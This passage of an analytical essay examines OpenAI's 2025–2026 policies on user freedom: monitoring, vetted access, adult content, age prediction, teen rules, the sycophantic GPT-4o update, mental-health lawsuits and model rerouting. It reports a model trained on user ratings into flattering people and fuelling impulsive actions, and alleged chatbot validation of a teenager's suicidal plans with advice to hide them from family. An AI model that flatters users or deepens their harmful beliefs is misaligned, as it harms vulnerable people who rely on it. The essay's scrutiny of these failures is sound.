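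OpenAI can't find the fraudster with the grandson letters without examining how people use the service, and people tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend. OpenAI promises "privacy safeguards" and "clear review processes" in its usage policies but doesn't describe either there.

Most people a monitoring system flags are likely to be innocent, because real threats are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a real threat, and a filter catches 99 per cent of these but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of ten million conversations, it would flag 99 real threats and about 10,000 harmless conversations. Human reviewers would read about a hundred innocent conversations for every dangerous one. The innocent ones might include a novelist's plan for a poisoning, or a woman's account of how much she hates her violent former husband.

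OpenAI could reduce this loss of privacy by skipping the human review, but then the filter's mistakes would lead directly to bans or police visits. It could instead train the model to refuse anything suspicious, which would leave less to monitor. The novelist would then keep her privacy, but the model wouldn't help with her plot. So some of the freedom users have in conversation depends on OpenAI's ability to monitor how they use it. Altman's principle doesn't mention this, and a user who values privacy more than freedom in conversation might prefer a different balance between the two.

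Banning a person also requires more information than banning an account, because OpenAI has to link that person's accounts to each other to close them and block new ones. This makes it harder for a banned fraudster to return under another name, but also harder for other users to keep parts of their lives separate. For example, a teacher might want one account for school and another for questions about her divorce, and a system that can link a fraudster's accounts can probably link hers.

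### Access for people whom OpenAI has vetted

The model can't tell from the text alone whether a request comes from an honest expert or a criminal. A security expert hired by a hospital to break into its network and report the weak points could type exactly the same request as a thief. A vaccine researcher may need a laboratory procedure that would also help someone spread a disease. Their own assurances don't help much, because criminals can give the same ones. If OpenAI wants to give honest experts more help, it has to check who they are outside the conversation.

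Under the usage policies, OpenAI can exempt specific partners from certain restrictions, which it calls "OpenAI-approved use". It decides case by case after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. It may require written terms, and an approval applies only to the partner, use and conditions specified. The one example in the policies is national security, intelligence and law enforcement, where OpenAI forbids any use without its review and approval. Approved customers must still keep human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force.

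Approval under the usage policies doesn't necessarily change what a model will write. The 2025 edition of the Spec forbids the model from providing any steps for creating or deploying biological weapons, and since this is a root-level rule, even a system message from OpenAI can't override it. A vetted biologist whose work required such details would presumably need a different version of the model. The rules are more flexible for cybersecurity, because testing a network with its owner's consent is not illicit and OpenAI can vary system-level rules according to who the user is.

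Vetting is one of the better answers to the problem of dual use because it can give experts more freedom without giving it to everyone. It also favours people who belong to institutions. A large hospital can describe its safeguards and sign written terms. An amateur who looks for security flaws at weekends may be just as skilled and honest, but she has no compliance department and must give up some privacy to prove who she is. OpenAI gives her no right to an exception even if she meets every condition.

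The November 2026 policies also require approval for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An ordinary application that uses a model doesn't need approval. OpenAI gives no reason for the rule, but vetting would accomplish little if someone OpenAI had turned away could get the same model from a reseller.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their identity or conduct. In 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concludes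 that the result is a licensing system in practice.

A programmer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 could do nothing to get it sooner. She hadn't broken any rules or been banned, so she couldn't get access by promising to comply or by appealing. The chain of command didn't help either, because it ranks instructions within a conversation, and she couldn't start one with the model.

Altman's principle could accommodate the decision. OpenAI might call it caution under uncertainty, or a trade of some empowerment for more resilience while the government examined the model. But Altman presented both as judgements that OpenAI would make, and this request came from outside. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. The commitment to users covers what OpenAI would "reasonably" allow and gives them no assurance about what a government will let OpenAI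 offer.

### Have any limits loosened since April?

Altman promised that OpenAI would relax constraints as it gathered more evidence. Except on sexual content, its published rules showed little sign of this by late November 2026. OpenAI says in its summary that it revises the usage policies partly to keep them from being too restrictive, but none of the four changes it lists loosens a limit. Two clarify restrictions on training rival models, protections for young people and requirements for high-stakes uses. The other two concern approval for national security and law enforcement uses and for services that pass on access to the models.

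The Model Spec formally loosens one limit by moving the rule on side effects to user level, but the change-log entry that Mowshowitz quotes cites no evidence for the change.

Other limits became tighter. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the end of October that OpenAI was tightening ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks, with some limits that apply "regardless of a user's age". *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reported that teenagers face stricter limits on firearms even when a question "appears harmless". The general rule about assuming the best would otherwise lead the model to answer such questions.

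Seven months is a short time to collect evidence about rare harms, so this record doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promise. The company could also loosen a limit without changing a published rule, by training its models to refuse less often, but outsiders would find it hard to connect such a change to particular evidence. Constantin reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If it includes how many people the company flagged, how many it banned and how often it was wrong, users can cite those figures when they argue that a limit is unnecessary.

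The ban on political persuasion aimed at particular groups would be a good limit to test first. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI described it as a cautious approach at a time when models were becoming more persuasive, and said it was exploring ways to let them do more. Researchers could show some voters a message tailored to their age and worries, and others a general message on the same subject. If the tailored message changed no more minds than the general one, OpenAI would have the kind of evidence that Altman said would lead it to relax a constraint.

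## What has the commitment meant for adult content and for users under 18?

In October 2025, Altman announced that adults would be allowed to use ChatGPT for erotica. OpenAI postponed the change twice and shelved it in March 2026, a month before Altman published the principles. Meanwhile, it tightened the rules for teenagers. The two efforts are connected because OpenAI can give adults more freedom than minors only if it can tell them apart.

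### Erotica in the Model Spec

In its first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told the model not to serve content unsuited to a professional conversation. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the rule, which listed erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity as examples. The standard was strict for a product that many people use alone at home, and OpenAI added a comment about possible changes.

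The rule was narrower by the 27 October 2025 edition, in which erotica is sensitive content that the model may produce in suitable contexts, including art. In one example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model should write the story and keep the sexual tension but leave out the explicit details.

The exception for art is hard to apply. The train story is fiction too, and the example doesn't show what would have made it artistic enough for an explicit scene. *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, accuses the company of "sterilizing art" and demands an adult mode with age checks. One user there asks what OpenAI counts as erotica, after ChatGPT told them that it would never allow explicit content again. (A chatbot's statements about its maker's plans are poor evidence of those plans.)

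In the same edition, OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since 2024, and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. It ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, which harm real people who haven't consented.

The rule on erotica has only system-level authority in that edition, so OpenAI can lift it for adults and keep it for minors. It could therefore have introduced an adult mode without changing any root-level rule.

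### Altman's promise and the delays

Altman announced the adult mode on X in mid-October 2025. He wanted ChatGPT to "treat adult users like adults" and to allow erotica for verified adults (Thurrott, *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*). After critics attacked the plan, he replied that OpenAI isn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, 16 October 2025).

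OpenAI first planned to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*, but missed that date. The next target was the first quarter of 2026, as TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports, but OpenAI delayed the launch again before the quarter ended. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson who told the news site Axios that the company wanted to focus on "a higher priority for more users right now", including gains in intelligence and personality. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

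On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed the hold, according to TechSpot. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counts the decision as the company's third big reversal in a week, after it closed its video app Sora and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed.

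The project still had no launch date on 6 September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026), and ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotica still applied. There is no sign that OpenAI had launched the mode by early December.

### The arguments for and against

The argument for adult mode is the usual one that adults should be able to choose what they read. A woman who wants an explicit story about two invented characters harms nobody by reading it, and she can already buy one in a bookshop. If OpenAI refuses to write it out of disapproval, it is imposing its taste on her, which is what Altman meant to reject with his remark about the moral police. The April principle also supports adult mode, since it aims to allow as much as OpenAI reasonably can.

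According to the Financial Times, as quoted by Thurrott, opponents' main objections were that a sexual chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachments to AI and could expose minors to sexual content.

Attachment is a worry because a chatbot, unlike a novel, can reply to its users and remember what they told it last week. A lonely person who has one play a lover every night might come to prefer it to meeting anyone. According to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), advisers warned that adult mode could become a "suicide coach". At the time, OpenAI was facing lawsuits over deaths and mental health crises.

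In response to this objection, OpenAI wanted to further study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

But the objection about emotional dependence applies much more strongly to some erotica than to others. A reader is unlikely to become attached to a single explicit story, but might become attached to a character after months of role-play. OpenAI could have allowed verified adults the stories and held back the role-play while it did its research. That would have given adults more freedom with little added risk of emotional dependence, though it would not have addressed the objection about minors.

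OpenAI's usage policies forbid exposing minors to age-inappropriate sexual content, and *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, also from OpenAI, explains that the bans extend to developers. An adult mode that let many teenagers in would have undermined these rules. Checking ages was the obvious remedy, but *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode* reports that the checks had unacceptable error rates.

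OpenAI's commercial interests could have favoured either offering erotica or avoiding it. Some people would presumably pay for it, and a competitor, Grok, already had a "Spicy" mode. But investors were among those who objected, despite the potential revenue, according to The Next Web. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode* connects the decision with a move away from consumer experiments and towards business customers and coding tools. Some of those customers, such as banks, may not want an AI supplier known for erotica.

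OpenAI had at least three reasons to stop, and only two were about harm. The other, which its spokesperson gave for the second delay, was about priorities. That is a normal reason to postpone a feature, but Altman didn't include it in the April principle. If OpenAI restricts adults because its engineers are busy, evidence about safety won't lift the restriction.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

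OpenAI published its plan for age prediction on 16 September 2025, a month before Altman promised erotica. *Building Towards Age Prediction* (2025) describes a system that would estimate whether a user was over or under 18 and choose the rules accordingly. OpenAI began rolling out the system on ChatGPT in January 2026, and TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces age prediction for ChatGPT safety controls* reproduces the company's announcement of 20 January.

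The system uses more than the age that people give. *OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT* reports that it combines behavioural signals with signals from the account. Behavioural signals might include the hours when someone is active, and account signals might include the account's age. Neither is conclusive. For example, a nurse who works nights and a teenager who can't sleep may both be typing at three in the morning.

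In December 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT defaults to the under-18 experience if the system isn't confident about someone's age or has too little information. OpenAI's August 2026 launch post for the teen version doesn't repeat this rule. It says only that people get that version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the system "estimates" that they are under 18, so it is unclear how sure the system has to be.

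An adult who ends up in the teen version by mistake can open ChatGPT's settings, choose "Verify age" and take a selfie, which an outside company called Persona checks. This is much better than having no appeal, but she must give a picture of her face to a company she may never have heard of to get back the access other adults have by default. Someone who uses ChatGPT to ask about an illness or a divorce may decide to put up with the teen version instead.

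### What a 5 per cent error rate would do

According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes. But its posts of December 2025 and August 2026 on protecting teenagers don't give a figure for how often the systems misjudge someone's age. OpenAI publishes some test results in its system cards, the documents that describe new models, but these tests measure how well a model answers teenagers on sensitive subjects, not how often the age system fails to identify a teenager.

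A hypothetical example shows why the figure matters. Suppose ChatGPT had one million users, 10 per cent of them minors, and the system misjudged 5 per cent of the minors and 5 per cent of the adults:

| | Teen version | Adult version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 140,000 | 860,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system would classify 95 per cent of people correctly, yet about a third of those in the teen version would be adults, because there are nine adults for every minor. Among a million users, 45,000 adults would be misclassified and have less freedom, while 5,000 minors would get the rules meant for adults.

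Appeals would correct only one of these errors, the placement of adults in the teen version. If two thirds of those adults verified their age, 15,000 would remain there. The 5,000 minors treated as adults are unlikely to report the mistake, since correcting it would put more restrictions on them.

OpenAI could make the system classify users as minors more readily. Suppose it then missed only 1 per cent of minors but misplaced 12 per cent of adults. Missed minors would fall from 5,000 to 1,000, and misplaced adults would rise from 45,000 to 108,000. For each extra minor it caught, the system would put about 16 more adults in the teen version, at least until they appealed.

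Whether that is worth it depends on what the adult version allows, because mistakes about minors matter more as OpenAI gives adults more latitude. As long as ChatGPT won't write explicit scenes for anybody, a minor mistaken for an adult can't get them either. If it wrote them for every user it took for an adult, all 5,000 missed minors could get them too.

Altman's plan was safer than that, because he promised erotica only to adults who had verified their age, and an estimate based on their habits would not have been enough. OpenAI would still have needed to know how many minors could pass the check, for instance by having an older brother do the face scan, but the number could be far below 5,000. However, adults would have had to prove their age, including the great majority whom the system had already correctly judged to be adults.

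### The rules for users under 18

The Under-18 Principles of December 2025 apply on top of the Model Spec's general rules, and OpenAI bases them on four commitments:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and point teenagers to people and resources they can trust.
- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.
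- Be transparent by setting clear expectations.

The first commitment is the main reason the promise of autonomy is weaker for minors. Altman wants adults to have very broad latitude with minimal harm, but he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. For teenagers, OpenAI has decided in advance that safety comes before autonomy, so if a 16-year-old girl wants something that would put her at risk, her wish can't outweigh the danger.

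OpenAI asks the model to take extra care with users under 18 on self-harm, romantic or sexual role-play, graphic content, dangerous activities and substances, body image, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Some of the resulting rules are stricter than those for adults and still apply if the user reframes the request. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, the ban on first-person romantic role-play holds even when the setting is fictional, historical or educational. A pupil studying *Romeo and Juliet* therefore can't rehearse the balcony scene with ChatGPT as Romeo, though ChatGPT can presumably explain the scene to her.

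There are good reasons to treat adults and minors differently. Teenagers are still learning to judge risks, and most societies let parents make some decisions for them. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of the principles, wants AI developers to be more protective of younger users. It also wants trusted adults to supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them, partly so that young people learn to think independently. On this view, restrictions on teenagers can help them make good choices as adults.

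That argument gets weaker as the teenager gets older. The same principles cover a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old student who is about to leave home. The student's freedom changes abruptly when she turns 18, provided the system identifies her as an adult. OpenAI could give older teenagers more latitude, as many parents do, but it would then have to distinguish a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old, which is presumably much harder than distinguishing either from a 40-year-old.

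In August 2026 OpenAI applied these principles in a separate teen version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stronger default protections and rules that bar ChatGPT from using romantic language with teenagers, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying this version becomes the default if "we predict you're under 18, or you've told us so". MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that adults can have the protections removed by verifying their age.

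The teen version also affects how young people learn. If a teenager asks for a quick answer to an algebra problem, ChatGPT can guide them through the steps instead. If they seem to be cutting corners on an assignment, it can redirect them to Study Mode, which uses questions and hints. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, GPT should raise the trade-off between a quick answer and learning with adults when their request conflicts with a goal they have stated. A teenager may not have stated a goal of learning algebra, but OpenAI assumes, as their parents and school do, that they should learn it.

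### What parents can control

Parents can make some decisions about ChatGPT that teenagers can't make themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that work through linked accounts. A parent can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and manage settings for sensitive content and data. Since August 2026, a parent or the teenager can also choose Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default.

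Elgan (2026) notes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that parents can't read their teenagers' conversations. OpenAI alerts parents in a limited number of high-risk situations and restricts what it tells them. This leaves teenagers some privacy. For example, a boy can ask ChatGPT whether he might be gay without his father reading the answer, and he might never have asked if he thought his father would see it.

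The compromise works only if the alerts arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American organisation Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no alerts came. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas.

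ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play, so the protection against adult content seems to work once ChatGPT treats someone as a teenager. The results don't show how many teenagers it fails to recognise, which was the bigger worry about an adult mode.

Elgan argues that the teen version amounts to an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot does harm, can switch the harmful features off, and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. This goes too far for features that adults want, just as a bar that refuses to serve a 15-year-old isn't admitting that it wrongs its other customers. But Elgan has a point about features that no adult asked for. If it is bad for a teenager when ChatGPT implies that it has feelings, respect for autonomy is a weak reason to let it mislead adults in the same way, since an adult who wants a chatbot to play a character with feelings could ask for one.

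### Does the case fit Altman's rule on caution and evidence?

In the April principle, Altman promised caution under uncertainty and looser constraints as evidence comes in. OpenAI's treatment of adult content fits the promise of caution well. The company held the feature back while it didn't know how explicit chats would affect people over time and its age checks were unreliable. Giving users the teen version when their age is unclear follows the same logic.

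OpenAI did things in the opposite order in October 2025, when Altman announced a December launch before the company had dealt with either problem. Under the April rule, it would have done the research before setting a date. OpenAI shelved the plan a month before the principles came out, so Altman may have been describing a lesson the company had just learnt.

The second half of the rule is harder to find in this case. OpenAI has named the subject it wants to research, which it hasn't done for most limits, but it hasn't set a deadline or said what result would be good enough. The research is also difficult while ChatGPT refuses to write erotica, because there are few explicit chats to study. OpenAI could recruit a few thousand verified adults, give half of them access for six months, and compare the two groups' loneliness and contact with friends. Six months is too short to reveal every long-term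 effect, but OpenAI would learn more from the study than it does from a ban.

So far the age checks have mostly tightened the rules, although OpenAI once presented them as a way to protect teenagers and give adults more freedom. Teenagers have received the protections, at least on paper, but so have adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers. Adults who prove their age get back the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which still won't write explicit scenes.

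None of this breaks the April promise, because Altman never mentioned erotica there and promised only what OpenAI can "reasonably" allow. A pause to study emotional attachment is reasonable because the risk is uncertain, but it becomes less reasonable the longer OpenAI goes without publishing results. This is especially true for a single explicit story, where the risk of attachment is small and checking the reader's age would address most of the other risks.

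## What happens when user choice conflicts with mental health?

OpenAI held back explicit stories for adults partly because it didn't know whether people would become attached to the chatbot telling them. It had already seen problems when ChatGPT gave people what they liked. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that made the model flatter its users. By December 2026, it faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, including several from families who say that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death.

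### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and by 27 April it saw that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

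The cause lay in the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a mixture of reward signals, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

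The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how a flattering answer can outscore a candid one without anyone at OpenAI deciding that flattery is good. Suppose a woman asks about her plan for a bakery. A candid answer scores 9 out of 10 for quality and 5 for how much she will like it, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If quality makes up 80 per cent of the total, the candid answer wins by 8.2 to 6.6. If quality makes up only 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.8 to 6.6.

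OpenAI's review before the launch missed the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the users' positive reactions. It later called that decision "the wrong call". On Sunday night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

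OpenAI then promised to treat personality, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its review and planned to let users who want to give feedback try updates early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce subtle changes in future.

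This episode wasn't a case of too much user autonomy, because nobody had requested the change. Someone who presses the thumbs-up button is saying that she liked one answer, not asking for a chatbot that agrees with her or choosing one for everybody else. OpenAI combined many of these ratings to change the chatbot, and applied the change even to people who had never pressed the button.

### How many people are affected?

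OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often people's conversations show signs of serious distress. The last column below applies its percentages to the 800 million weekly users Altman claimed that month.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
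| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These are estimates of what people's messages look like, and they are easy to misread. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but someone in a manic episode may be asking for help with a business plan. The figures also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. It has so many users that large numbers of them would be suicidal even if it had no effect on their mood or improved it. And because such conversations are rare, a small error in the detection method could change the estimates a lot.

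OpenAI published the estimates when it described an update made on 3 October with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It claimed that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, on test prompts, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 per cent for psychosis and from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide.

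The tests show that ChatGPT had a lot of room for improvement, and that about one in eleven difficult conversations about suicide still went wrong. Because the test conversations were deliberately difficult, the results don't mean that ChatGPT had been failing most people with psychosis. The size of the gain depends on who measures it and against what. OpenAI reported about 80 per cent fewer bad responses on emotional attachment, but *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* notes that expert reviewers found a 42 per cent improvement over the earlier model.

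### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to measure effects rather than signs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks under one of nine conditions. Each condition combined one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one of three topics (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything the participant liked). Participants sent more than 300,000 messages in total.

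The assigned voice and topic made little consistent difference. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to end the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

But participants chose how long they used ChatGPT, so heavy use may have made some people lonely, or people who were becoming lonely may have used it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Most participants talked to ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about someone who uses it for six hours a night.

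Stronger experiments, on flattery rather than loneliness, appeared in *Science* in 2026. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often. In three experiments, 2,405 people considered a personal conflict with the help of either a flattering model or a more balanced one. After a single exchange, those who got flattery were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

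Because the researchers assigned the flattery at random, it must have caused the difference. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. This is awkward for any company that learns from its users' approval, because the people whose judgement suffered gave the better ratings. But the experiments measured intentions shortly after a conversation about everyday quarrels, so they don't show that flattery causes delusions or suicide.

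### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August, in the first suit of its kind against the company.

The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement before his safety. Adam died two weeks before the flattering update came out, so his parents' complaint is about the earlier version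 of GPT-4o.

In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm and suicide to keep people using the product. They allege that ChatGPT once had to refuse to discuss self-harm, but that OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to keep talking shortly before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. They also allege that in February 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI took suicide off its list of prohibited content and merely told the model to take care in risky situations.

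A rule that a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal user is not reckless in itself, because someone who is refused may have nobody else to tell. Crisis helplines keep people on the line for the same reason. But a chatbot can keep someone company without answering every question he asks, and the Raines' most serious allegations are about what ChatGPT told their son. If the Raines are right about the instructions he received, OpenAI can't defend them by saying that refusing to talk would also have been harmful.

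OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards.

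The hundred referrals are relevant but not decisive. If a friend told a boy a hundred times to see a doctor, and in between told him to hide his plans from his mother, few people would judge the friend by the referrals alone. The boy's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but they also gave OpenAI more reason to be careful with him once he had mentioned them. The terms-of-use argument is the weakest ethically, because it makes a suicidal 16-year-old responsible for the safeguards.

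On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post on helping people in crisis that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its training. People who depend on a chatbot have the longest conversations, so the safeguards were least reliable for those who most needed them.

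### Where the lawsuits stand

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reports that four of the seven had died by suicide, and that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In February 2026, a California judge ordered that such cases, including the Raines', be coordinated in San Francisco. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), there were twelve by June, and the first eight included five wrongful death claims. Two of the dead were 16 and 17. The other three were 23, 26 and 48, so a version of ChatGPT for teenagers would not have protected them.

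The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the number of cases had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, and that they are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a manufacturer is responsible for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, they would generally have to prove that the company was careless.

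The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusion that she was a threat to him before he killed her and himself. A federal judge has let a related suit go ahead alongside the one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, four months after Florida did. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products are safe. The states also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it manipulates users and makes them dependent.

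These remain allegations, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which parts of the conversations to quote. Still, several of the suits would push OpenAI in the same direction if they succeeded. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, complain that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services when he spoke of suicide. A chatbot that did both might save lives, but it might also teach people with suicidal thoughts to hide them, including the many who would never have acted on them and only wanted to talk in confidence.

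### Moving sensitive conversations to another model

OpenAI's first major response was a system that detects signs of acute distress and passes the message to a model that reasons for longer before it replies, even if the user has picked a different model. OpenAI began testing the system in September 2025 and expected the reasoning models to follow its safety rules more consistently. It also added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

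Many subscribers objected because they had paid for access to GPT-4o and sometimes got a different model without any notice in the conversation. They could not turn the switching off. Some complained that ordinary sadness or a line of fiction was enough to trigger it, and that OpenAI was treating them as patients.

Nick Turley, then the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell people which model was active if they asked. That answers part of the complaint, since a woman who mentions her late mother can return to her chosen model in her next message. But she would have to suspect a switch and ask about it to find out that it had happened.

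OpenAI has a good case for rerouting a message from someone who seems to be in danger, but a much weaker one for doing so silently. Adding a short label identifying the reply as another model's would have taken almost no effort, and users could then have judged how often the system rerouted messages by mistake. A label might upset someone in crisis who noticed that a machine had classified them, but OpenAI could have worded it neutrally.

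OpenAI's second response was to change the Model Spec. According to the same report on the October 2025 update, the model was now supposed to support people's real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress, and notice indirect signs of self-harm. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

The rule about ungrounded beliefs fits fairly easily with autonomy. If a man believes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radio, ChatGPT doesn't respect his autonomy by helping him decode them, because his choice rests on a false belief. The rule about relationships is harder to reconcile with autonomy, because it could override the choice of a widow who has a few friends and simply likes talking to ChatGPT in the evening. The trial's finding about heavy users doesn't show that her choice is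 wrong.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and took away the older models at once. Users protested that the new model was colder. Some had used GPT-4o for creative writing and knew how to get good work out of it, and others described losing a friend or partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

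OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, along with several other models, after announcing the decision on 29 January. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time and preferred its warmth. It said it had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It wanted to concentrate on the models that most people use.

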